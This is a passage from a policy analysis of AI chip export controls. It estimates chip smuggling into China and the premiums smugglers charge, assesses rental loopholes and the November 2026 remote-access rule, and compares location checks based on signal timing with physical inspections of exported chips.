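|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | | 103,000 | |
| ChinaTalk | | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 159,000 | 480,000 |

For the two years together, Epoch's total is 23% higher than the others in chips but 47% higher in H100e. Half or more of the H100e gap comes from different assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch assumes more of Nvidia's newer models, and the Super Micro indictment, which covers B200 servers, supports that assumption. The estimates agree more closely on the number of chips, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed much of CNAS's model of the dealers, so an error by CNAS would affect all three.

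CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers have a reason to exaggerate.

Customs data are a source independent of dealers and prosecutors. In September 2026 Epoch compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records, as summarized in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 91,000 H100s at the price on Lui's invoice, a fifth of Epoch's total. Chinese importers have less reason to misreport to Chinese customs than smugglers have to misreport to Malaysian customs.

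The gap may also have innocent causes. Countries often disagree about where a shipment came from when it passes through a third port, and some of the servers may not have held controlled chips. Epoch claims only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling.

Import figures for Malaysia alone are weaker evidence, because the country was also rapidly building data centers and server factories. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), relaying a social-media post about Taiwanese data, reported that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion worth of graphics processors in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.9 billion in all of 2024. TrendForce (2025) also reported that Super Micro's new plant in Johor could produce 5,000 racks a month.

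At the other extreme, the nonprofit research group C4ADS (2026) identified 50 individual shipments that carried restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian data. Some dealers told reporters that they labeled chips as tea or toys, and this kind of search misses such shipments.

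### What a smuggled chip costs

The resale premium is how far the price of a smuggled chip exceeds its lawful price. Epoch's tables include two deals with both prices and one with only the resale price.

| Deal | Lawful price per chip | Resale price per chip | Premium per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 chips, $50m resold for $103m | $25,000 | $51,500 | $26,500 |
| 4,800 chips, $180m resold for $230m | $37,500 | $47,900 | $10,400 |
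| 2,400 chips, resold for $120m | Not given | $50,000 | Unknown |

The three resale prices are close together, averaging about $49,000, but the lawful prices vary more. Epoch probably calculated the $25,000 in the first row by multiplying the number of chips by a standard price, since two other deals in its list also come to exactly $25,000 a chip. But smugglers often deal in complete servers, which cost more per chip because they include processors, memory and networking. If the first deal was for servers, Lui's $35,000 is a better estimate of the lawful price, and the premium falls from $26,500 to $16,500. The third deal, which CNAS describes as an order for servers, then has a premium of $15,000.

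A reasonable central figure for the premium is $14,000 per chip, the average resale price of $49,000 less the $35,000 on Lui's invoice. Epoch suggests that resale prices may be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which would make the premium $17,500 to $35,000 on a $35,000 chip. The ratio in the 4,800-chip deal was only 1.3. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes paid even less, $1.7 million for 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, or about $30,000 each. However, C4ADS's summary does not name the models, and the chips were bundled into larger contracts, so the seller could have charged part of their price under other items.

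The premium includes the smuggler's profit as well as the cost of smuggling. The lawful price is $35,000, so if officers seize one chip in ten, each chip that arrives has cost the smuggler $38,900. At a resale price of $49,000, that leaves $10,100 to cover freight, shell companies, bribes, the risk of prison and profit, and nobody outside the trade knows how it is split. An evader that sets up its own shell company might keep the profit and pay less than the premium.

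The same calculation limits the share of chips that officers could have been seizing. A smuggler with no other expenses would break even selling at $49,000 a chip if 29% of the chips were lost. Since smugglers had other expenses and stayed in business, they must have expected to lose a smaller share. Hao Global seems to have done much worse. At $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips, but Epoch counts only 1,776 of its chips as having reached China. The rest includes seizures, failed attempts and goods sent elsewhere. Investigators caught that ring, so its losses are a poor guide to those of other smugglers.

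Buyers of smuggled chips bear some costs that the price doesn't include. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it provides no service or support for diverted machines (*Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware*, 2026). If a tenth of the chips fail in their first two years, a rate invented for illustration, and the buyer replaces each one at $49,000, that adds an average of $4,900 per chip. Waiting for a shipment that might never arrive is another cost.

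The premium also moves with demand. Chinese buyers lost their main lawful alternative when BIS restricted the H20 in April 2025, and the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips reached China in about three months. The $510 million burst in the Super Micro indictment falls in the same period, though the H20 ban may not be the only reason for that burst, since newer chips were also becoming available that spring. When demand rises, buyers may pay more for smuggled chips even if smuggling has become no harder. A government that watched only the premium could therefore mistake a shortage for successful enforcement.

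Most of these prices are also old. Reporters published the three deals in 2024, before Nvidia's B200 was widely on sale. The Financial Times reported the 2025 sales as a dollar value, and dividing that by Epoch's chip count gives about $42,000 a chip. But Epoch must have assumed a price to get its count, so the $42,000 reflects that assumption more than the market price.

### How the premium limits the value of hardening

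Suppose a company may lawfully buy a governed chip but wants to use it in ways its license forbids. It can either break the chip's governance mechanism or pay the premium for a smuggled chip without one. Breaking the mechanism is cheaper only if it costs less than the premium, about $14,000 per chip on the central figure. Tamper resistance that costs more than that to defeat is therefore stronger than it needs to be, as long as smugglers can supply chips without the mechanism.

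The limit is lower still for a buyer barred from having the chips at all. As long as smugglers offer the same model without safeguards, even a mechanism that costs $100 to defeat is enough to make that buyer choose the unprotected chip. All the chips in the court cases lacked safeguards.

The premium smugglers charge determines which licensed buyers would rather break the previous section's hypothetical safeguards than buy smuggled chips. The software lock costs little per chip to bypass once someone has cracked it, while the physical seal takes $20,000 of work on every chip.

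| Premium on a smuggled chip | Breaking the software lock is cheaper for buyers of more than | Breaking the physical seal is cheaper for buyers of more than |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2,020 chips | Never |
| $14,000 | 1,440 chips | Never |
| $22,000 | 910 chips | 2,500 chips |
| $30,000 | 670 chips | 500 chips |

At $14,000, a government gains nothing by strengthening the seal, but it does gain by strengthening the software lock, since any buyer of several thousand chips would find the lock worth cracking.

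Stricter enforcement could change this comparison. If officers seized one chip in four instead of one in ten, a smuggler's cost for each chip that arrived would rise from $38,900 to $46,700. If smugglers passed all of that increase on to buyers, the premium would rise from $14,000 to about $22,000, and buyers of more than 2,500 chips would begin to prefer breaking the seal. A stronger seal would be worth having only at that point, which is the complementarity described in the earlier theory. The prices of breaking the seal are still invented.

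Evaders may turn to breaking safeguards sooner once only old chips lack them, and the prices above give a rough idea of what they would then pay. The B200 has 2.3 times the TPP of the H100. Suppose a governed chip as fast as the B200 costs $50,000 lawfully and another $14,000 to smuggle, and the only chips still available without safeguards are H100s at $49,000 each. The governed chip does the work of $111,000 worth of H100s, so an evader could spend up to $47,000 on breaking it before H100s became the cheaper choice. A mechanism that was far stronger than necessary in the first years could then be too weak. But smugglers have already taken B200s without safeguards to China, so that situation is some way off.

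The test attacks proposed earlier would show where a real mechanism falls in this range. The invented result of about $14,000 a chip for an evader with 10,000 chips happens to equal the central figure for the premium.

### Transit countries

The smugglers in these cases usually sent chips from the United States to China through other countries. Super Micro's servers allegedly went through Taiwan and another country in Southeast Asia, Janford Realtor's chips through Malaysia and Thailand, and Lui's through Malaysia and Singapore. In another case, the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged plan to use Thailand. According to the theory, the cost of the route should depend on the least strict of these countries, unless the United States can close the route through that country from outside.

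Malaysia became stricter after American pressure. Its trade minister said in March 2025 that Washington had asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that he had formed a task force to tighten the rules (Fortune, 2025). That July, Malaysia introduced controls on American AI chips leaving the country. By then the Janford shipments and most of the Super Micro diversion with a dollar figure had already taken place, so the records here are too early to test whether the controls worked. The alleged email to a Malaysian official in the Lui case raises the worry that someone in the government may have known about a diversion without stopping it. The accusation is untested, and the official may have had nothing to do with export controls.

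Singapore charged three people under its ordinary fraud law in February 2025, in a case involving $390 million of server transactions, according to CNAS. Fraud charges let a country punish people who lie to suppliers about where servers are going, even if it hasn't adopted the American rules. In November 2026 Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said it was also investigating Super Micro and complained that the company had given it only limited cooperation. Super Micro replied that it had been responsive, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. A transit country that is willing to enforce can still depend on evidence held by a company in California.

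In August 2026 Taiwan indicted nine people over exports to China of servers containing Nvidia's B300, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. The B300 is newer than any chip in the American cases. The nine reportedly include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees, who allegedly helped forge documents. No convictions have been reported yet. If the charges hold up, the smugglers had help inside the companies that were supposed to screen buyers, and stricter paperwork would not have stopped them.

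Governments in three transit countries have thus moved further toward the American position than a simple weakest-link model would predict. But smugglers can use other countries. C4ADS found small quantities of chips passing through Vietnam and India, neither of which is among the five countries for which the United States added license requirements in November 2026. If smugglers can expand those routes cheaply, tighter rules in Malaysia and Singapore will raise the premium only by the cost of the detour.

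## Market and regulatory records: overseas cloud, licensed sales and Chinese-made chips

Catching more smugglers doesn't stop a Chinese company from getting computing power by other routes. Until November 2026, it could rent Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia or Indonesia, apparently legally. Since January 2026, US policy has let exporters apply to sell it the H200. It can also buy Chinese-made chips when manufacturers have some to spare. The cost and capacity of these routes limit how much a government gains from policing smugglers or making chips harder to tamper with.

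### Renting and buying abroad

The October 2023 rule required a license to export chips to a third country "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. It did not say whether a Malaysian company needed a license if it bought chips and rented them to a Chinese customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon appeared regularly among the top ten importers of American AI chips, as the National Law Review recounts, and developers built data centers there to serve China. Some of the chips probably reached China illegally, but a company that could rent chips had less reason to smuggle them.

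Most of what is known about individual deals comes from the Wall Street Journal. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, to build AI models on Nvidia servers there and take the models home, according to a Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025). Later that year INF Tech, a Chinese startup, signed up to use 32 server racks that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat installed in Jakarta. Each rack holds 72 chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, so the total was 2,304 chips, worth about $100 million. 3DTested adds that the server supplier, Aivres, found the Chinese customer before Indosat bought the machines. (The headline of PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* has the chips themselves going to China, but it seems to be describing the same rental.)

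In a larger deal, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was working with a Southeast Asian company, Aolani Cloud, to install 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). Aolani said it was then operating about $100 million of hardware, or 4% of the planned $2.5 billion. Another Malaysian data center, called A201, is due to open in 2027 and supply a large Chinese technology company, according to a New York Times report cited in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*.

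These reports give the price of the hardware, which the operator has to recover through the rent. The table converts that price to a price per H100e using TPP and compares it with the average resale price of smuggled chips.

| Chips | Reported value | Per chip | Per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, 2,304 B200s in Jakarta | $100m | $43,400 | $19,100 |
| ByteDance, 36,000 B200s planned in Malaysia | $2.5bn | $69,400 | $30,500 |
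| Smuggled H100s on sale in China | | $49,000 | $49,000 |

Over four years of constant use, ByteDance's figure comes to $0.87 per H100e per hour and the smuggled chip's to $1.40, before electricity, buildings and the operator's profit. Newer chips offer more computing power per dollar, which explains part of the gap. A company that rents the same chip avoids the smuggler's premium of about $14,000, needs no shell company and doesn't risk seizure, but it has to pay the operator a profit.

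Some Chinese companies also bought chips for their own subsidiaries abroad. The 2023 rule covered such sales, but Crowell & Moring (2026) point out that BIS's decision in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had left this in doubt. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that the 2023 rule still applied. Tom's Hardware (2026) relayed an unconfirmed claim that subsidiaries had bought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips in the meantime. The guidance stopped new sales but did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

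### Megaspeed: chips imported and chips counted

It is hard to tell from outside a data center whether a company is renting chips to Chinese customers or shipping them to China. Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, rented Nvidia chips to customers including Alibaba. Malaysian and Indonesian customs records show that it imported about 136,000 chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. More than half were Blackwells, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, and nobody has publicly explained where the rest of the money for the chips came from.

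Nvidia's own teams visited Megaspeed's data centers and saw only a few thousand Blackwells, according to Crypto News Navigator, another outlet relaying Bloomberg, but Nvidia said it had accounted for all the chips. In December 2025 it said it had checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware, without saying how many chips it found there. Chips stored in a warehouse have not been smuggled, but they are not being rented out. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that two of the eight data center operators Nvidia told Washington it had visited said they held no Megaspeed hardware.

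The best-known number in the case, a shortfall of 50,000 chips, may reflect gaps in Nvidia's sales records rather than missing chips. The previous section followed Epoch AI in treating it as the difference between what Megaspeed imported and what Nvidia could find on site. Stanciuc describes it as a gap in Nvidia's count of the chips that its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed. If that is right, the shortfall is weak evidence of where the chips are. Megaspeed accounts for two fifths of the smuggling in Epoch's list of public allegations, so that part of the estimate would rest on weaker evidence than it seemed to.

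Power capacity gives a rough check on chip counts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*, Megaspeed had 68.4 megawatts at a Malaysian site, which the landlord has since given to another tenant. Assuming each Blackwell chip needs about 1.8 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server, the site could run about 38,000 of them. That is well short of 136,000, but Megaspeed also used other sites, and older chips need less power. An inspector would need the power contracts for every site to make a useful comparison.

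According to a joint statement with the Commerce Department (Department of Justice, 2026), Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company together with Singaporean police. The Department of Justice then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments announced no charges. Malaysia is examining whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary re-exported any chips, but the country's prime minister says there is no evidence that it did. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

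Megaspeed kept receiving chips after the inspection. Stanciuc cites Malaysian trade records showing that at least 17,544 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, arrived in November 2025, five months after Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Nvidia says its ban is still in place and that Commerce has allowed it to send only parts and replacements. If the records and Nvidia are both right, another company supplied the chips, which is possible because a manufacturer can refuse to sell to a customer without controlling what its distributors do.

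### The November 2026 rule

The rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the center gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or one of 21 other countries under a US arms embargo. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold in H100s is

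12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

and the 758th chip takes a data center over the limit. That is 95 servers of eight chips each, which would cost about $27 million at the price on the invoice in the Lui case. Five racks of B200s also exceed it. INF Tech's 32 racks come to seven times the limit, and ByteDance's planned 36,000 chips to 108 times.

Under the assumptions used earlier for hidden chips, 757 H100s running for 90 days would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Running for a full year, they would fall just short of it. The threshold is high enough for a startup or a university but too low for a company training a leading model on one site.

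A chip seller must obtain its data center customer's screening records, including who owns or controls each client. If the data center will not provide them, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use. Sites that share work as a single pool count as one data center, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The requirement also applies if an operator later starts renting its existing chips to Chinese customers, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. BIS will decide these applications case by case, without the presumption of denial that applies to shipping the strongest chips to China.

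The same rule requires licenses for Malaysia and four other countries, but exempts companies with an American parent if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports of the products, quantities and recipients. When deciding on licenses, BIS will consider how well each country enforces its own export controls. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, where only transactions between preapproved entities are exempt.

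The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce has also warned that it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or Entity List designations. In the earlier model of a strict country and a lax one, this threat serves the same purpose as the side payment. Malaysia's trade minister had said a few days earlier that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, the figures that were missing in the Megaspeed case.

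### Objections and gaps

WilmerHale mainly objects that BIS may lack the legal power to do this. The rule reverses BIS's earlier advice on rentals, and BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it the authority but has not become law. BIS now says that its 2023 rule already covered data centers where Chinese companies bought the chips or used more than half of the computing power, and it asks companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls these claims about past deals contestable. A court that agreed could reopen part of the route.

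BIS did not write the rule, which the announcement credits to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen before. BIS's small enforcement staff will still have to apply the rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed it in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

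The rule also has gaps. WilmerHale notes that existing operators need a license if they provide "significant" computing power, which BIS does not define, though it probably means the same 12 million TPP. The firm also calls the threshold low, since it is less than half of the AI Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance. The National Law Review points out that the rule does not cover chips in the United States, because nobody has exported them. A Chinese company can therefore still rent American servers. This may be the least harmful route to leave open, because American investigators can watch those servers more easily than servers in Johor, but the rule does not set up any monitoring of it.

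A large customer could also try to spread its work over data centers that share nothing. ByteDance would need 109 of them to replace its planned 36,000 chips without any site exceeding the limit. If contracts and front companies cost $200,000 per site, a figure invented for illustration, the total would be about $22 million, or less than $300 per H100e. The larger obstacle would be technical. Connecting the sites to train one model might turn them into "linked" data centers, while keeping them apart would limit the company to smaller jobs. The rule therefore hinders training large models more than running finished ones, which is work that companies can easily divide among sites.

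Another exception covers commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. ByteDance's main products depend on such systems. The chips can also do other work, so BIS will have to rely on what operators tell it or find a way to check.

### Licensed sales of the H200

The US government more or less sets the price and quantity of chips sold to China under license. The January 2026 policy covers the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, but only if they were already on sale in the United States when the policy came out (Federal Register, 2026). Nvidia therefore can't design another chip to fit just under the limit, as it did with the A800 and the H20. Exporters must also list remote users in China and seven other countries (Federal Register, 2026) and confirm that no banned user will get access after the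 sale, even remotely (Morgan Lewis, 2026).

The volume limit is half of what the exporter ships to American customers, so it will tighten without any new decision in Washington as those customers move to newer chips. If Nvidia sold 300,000 H200s in the United States in a year, it could send 150,000 to China. If American sales then fell to 50,000, the Chinese allowance would fall to 25,000.

The head of export enforcement said that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, but that statement covered only about the first six weeks of the policy. In theory, the H200 would be a cheap route. If it costs $32,000 and Nvidia passes on the whole 25% fee, a Chinese buyer would pay $40,000 for a chip with the same TPP as an H100, compared with about $49,000 for a smuggled one, and would also get Nvidia's support. BIS could close the route without investigators by refusing applications or changing the policy.

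### Chinese-made chips

Estimates of Chinese output vary widely, and most are for Huawei alone. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best model, the 910C, in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) for all its Ascend models. A 910C uses two dies, so 1.6 million dies would be enough for 800,000 of them.

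A 910C has about four fifths of an H100's TPP. If Huawei's 2026 output only matched Kessler's ceiling for 2025, it would equal about 160,000 H100e. Huawei's plan for the 910C would equal 480,000 H100e, and its upper limit for dies would equal 640,000, about the same as Epoch's central estimate of all chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The two higher figures are plans, which Huawei may miss because of faulty chips or a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. TPP also overstates the Ascend's practical value, since most AI software was written for Nvidia's chips and has to be adapted.

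The United States can still restrict what Huawei and its suppliers buy abroad. The November rule removes some of the ways a foreign chip factory could show that a chip was not controlled. It also requires a license for advanced chips if BIS has not approved or authorized the company that designed them. This requirement targets front companies like those Huawei used at TSMC, but it also affects honest designers. Holland & Knight warns that Israeli companies, which cannot qualify as authorized, face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

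### Have hardware controls been outgrown?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chip controls will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, even with better enforcement. Developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms instead of more computing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model for far less than its American competitors charged. Much of AI's economic value may also come from the widespread use of smaller models, which takes fewer advanced chips.

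The argument is right about any fixed level of capability. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and better algorithms cut that requirement by two-thirds every year. In two years it would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which 757 H100s could perform in 14 months. By then a fixed TPP limit would no longer stop anyone from training the model, and BIS would have to keep lowering the threshold.

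The argument that better algorithms can make up for fewer chips is weaker as a claim about the race between the United States and China. An American laboratory can adopt the same algorithms, and if it has ten times as many chips, it can do ten times as much with them. Chatham House concedes that the controls limit the computing power of Chinese companies. Those companies also behave as if chips matter. A firm that could make up the difference with better algorithms would have little reason to plan for $2.5 billion worth of Blackwell chips in Malaysia.

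Chatham House recommends governing AI through thresholds on computing power, limits on how people can use finished models, and checks on cloud customers. It expects adversaries to find it much harder to get around all three at once. That holds for a company that depends on foreign servers and foreign models. But a company running its own model on smuggled or Chinese chips in its own building has no cloud provider to deceive and nobody to limit its queries, so usage limits and cloud checks don't make its route more expensive.

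### What the lawful routes do to other spending

To apply the minimum-cost argument to these routes with rough prices, suppose that a large Chinese buyer can rent an H100e for the equivalent of $35,000, buy a licensed H200 for $40,000, buy a smuggled chip for $49,000, or use Chinese chips at an effective $55,000, including the cost of adapting its software. Suppose also that smuggling a governed chip and breaking its safeguards costs $69,000. The $49,000 figure comes from the court and dealer records, and the others are assumptions. The table shows what the government gains by spending enough to raise the smuggled price by $10,000.

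| Situation | Buyer pays per H100e | Gain from making smuggling $10,000 costlier |
|---|---|---|
| Renting is open | $35,000 | 0 |
| Large rentals blocked, H200s available | $40,000 | 0 |
| Large rentals blocked, no H200s | $49,000 | $6,000 |
| Large rentals blocked, no H200s, Chinese chips sold out | $49,000 | $10,000 |

A crackdown on smugglers adds either nothing or $10,000 a chip to this buyer's cost, depending on decisions about the other routes. The remote-access rule adds $5,000 if H200s are available and $14,000 if they are not, so licensing H200s would remove almost two thirds of the rule's effect on this buyer. Stronger chip hardening adds nothing in any row, because smuggled chips without safeguards cost $20,000 less than breaking a governed one. Even if those smuggled chips ran out, hardening would still add nothing as long as Chinese chips were available at $55,000.

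Limited supplies weaken these caps. If Chinese companies wanted 1.5 million H100e in a year, Huawei's planned 480,000 and a full allowance of 150,000 H200s would leave them 870,000 short. Buyers who couldn't get these chips would have to rent or smuggle, and raising the cost of those routes would still hurt them. The caps apply fully only to buyers that can count on getting the chips, such as a state laboratory with priority access to Huawei's.

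US policy has changed the cheapest route several times in little more than three years.

| Date | Change | Effect on routes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | BIS tightens chip limits but leaves rentals unclear | Renting in Southeast Asia grows |
| April 2025 | BIS restricts the H20 | Buyers turn to smuggled chips |
| May 2025 | BIS stops enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule | Some overseas subsidiaries buy directly |
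| January 2026 | BIS allows applications to sell the H200 | A lawful purchase becomes possible |
| May 2026 | BIS confirms that subsidiaries need licenses | Direct purchases abroad close, renting continues |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts large rentals | Small rentals and American data centers stay open |

The effects in the table are partly inferred from timing, and other things were changing too, such as the supply of Blackwells. But these decisions all took legal force quickly, whereas Petrie and Aarne expect governed chips to need at least 3.7 years to displace older ones. A government that starts paying for hardening now can't know which row of the table will apply when the chips are ready. It could reduce that uncertainty by putting the rental restrictions into a statute such as the Remote Access Security Act, which would cost little compared with a hardening program. Without such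 a statute, a single court ruling could make renting the cheapest route again, which would make the hardening ineffective.

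## Simulations and first deployments: checking where exported chips are

Hardened chips will take years to arrive, but a software update can add a location check to chips that customers already own. The check only gives investigators a lead, so its value is limited by their ability to follow up.

### What a quick reply proves

The timing check turns the delay in a chip's reply into a limit on its distance from a trusted server. In optical fiber, light covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, worked through an example in 2024 with real network measurements. A message between a server in Osaka and a data center in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds each way, so a chip that answers this quickly can be no farther from Osaka than

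4.665 × 200 = 933 km

which makes it implausible that the chip is in China. If the Japanese buyer had resold the chip to a company in Shanghai, each trip would take 24.24 milliseconds and the limit would be 4,848 kilometers. That doesn't prove that the chip is in China, but nobody could rule it out.

An evader's signals can travel faster over a private line than over the ordinary internet, and radio or laser links might be faster than light in fiber. A cautious regulator would therefore assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometers per millisecond, which nothing can exceed. The limit for the Tokyo chip then grows to 1,400 kilometers, just enough to include Shanghai, so an honest owner fails the check. IAPS thought that honest owners might fail more than half the time. The remedy is to put servers closer to the chips. IAPS expected one server to be able to cover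 a major city or subregion in East Asia, and several dozen at most to cover the world.

Malaysia is easier to check than Japan because it is farther from China. Johor, where many of the new data centers are, lies more than 1,900 kilometers from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province. A server in Johor could accept any reply that arrived within 12 milliseconds of its message, because even if the signals traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip could be at most 1,800 kilometers away. A chip in a nearby data center would reply in a fraction of that time.

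The method works badly near borders. IAPS gives the example of a chip in the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad whose owner claims it is in Gdansk, about 100 kilometers away in Poland. Combining measurements from several servers can narrow down the chip's position, but internet traffic takes such indirect routes that the estimate is often too rough to tell two neighboring cities apart.

### What the servers cost

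IAPS estimated that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It estimated that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, and called these figures extremely tentative. At those rates, 36 servers would cost $270,000 to $810,000 over three years. Forty-eight servers over four years could cost up to $1.4 million, which is less than the price of 30 smuggled H100s. These totals exclude the cost of the engineers who adapt the chips' software and the investigators who follow up.

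In 2025 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* was more cautious than earlier work about the chip's side of the exchange. It rated timing checks as highly feasible but allowed two to four years for them. It also doubted that the H100's protection against reinstalling older firmware was secure enough. If it isn't, an owner could go back to a version without the check. A secure version might then need new chips, which would bring the cost closer to that of hardening than to that of a few dozen servers.

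A first version arrived sooner than that. By December 2025 Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia released it to all customers in May 2026. IAPS was right that the software was feasible, but the release doesn't show how well it would work against an owner determined to fake a chip's location.

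### Signals against inspectors

The most systematic comparison of ways to locate chips is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in October 2026 by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Feldgoise told Tavenner that they required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They assessed physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation by satellite, by the networks a chip connects to, and by signal timing. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

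IAPS cited researchers who spent about $200 to build a device that fakes satellite positions. Video inspections are cheaper than visits, but an owner could stage them or generate the footage with AI, according to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

The CSET researchers compared the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios, modeling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than timing in any scenario. Feldgoise added that timing has serious limitations and that inspections remain a useful supplement, especially for following up.

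An example with invented numbers shows what such a ranking depends on. Suppose Nvidia's customers have 1,000 data centers of equal size abroad, and 50 of them have diverted their chips. A visit costs $20,000 and always uncovers a diversion. A timing system costs $2 million a year, including staff, and flags 40 of the 50. Random visits would find an average of 2.5 diverting data centers per million dollars, while the timing system would flag 20.

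Nobody knows how many smugglers there are, but the number does not affect this ranking. If only ten data centers had diverted their chips, both methods would find a fifth as many, and timing would still be eight times better per dollar. The size of the fleet matters because the timing system costs the same however many chips it covers. With 100 data centers and five diversions, the timing system would flag two per million dollars and random visits would find 2.5. Inspections never outperformed timing in CSET's simulation, so its scenarios probably did not combine a small fleet with an expensive timing system.

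The measure counts the diverted chips a method detects, but a detected chip may go on training models in Shenzhen. Feldgoise expects checks to deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but he calls the exact amount unknowable. Ranking methods by chips detected therefore shows which to buy first, but not how much computing power either method would keep from evaders.

### When nobody answers

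The timing system also flags some honest data centers, because their networks are congested or their chips are switched off or under repair. If it flags a tenth of the 950 honest data centers in the example, the list contains 95 false alarms and 40 real cases. An inspector who visits a data center on the list then has a 30% chance of finding a diversion, compared with 5% for a random visit.

| Honest data centers flagged by mistake | Diversions found with no visits | With 20 visits | With 100 visits |
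|---|---|---|---|
| No timing system | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.6 | 7.8 |
| 10% | 0 | 5.9 | 30 |
| 2% | 0 | 14 | 40 |

Timing and inspections are complements because the timing system, however accurate, finds nothing that an investigator could take to court without an inspection, and it makes inspections more productive. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, each inspection is six times as productive, but most of that benefit disappears at 50%. This is why the choice between the fiber speed and the vacuum speed matters so much.

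In the same example, the timing system is worth buying only if the budget exceeds about $2.4 million. With $2 million, a government can make 100 random visits and find five diversions, or buy the system and confirm none because it has no money left for visits. With $4 million, it can make 200 random visits and find ten diversions, or buy the system and make 100 targeted visits, which find 30. IAPS recommends much the same order, with timing checks first and video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

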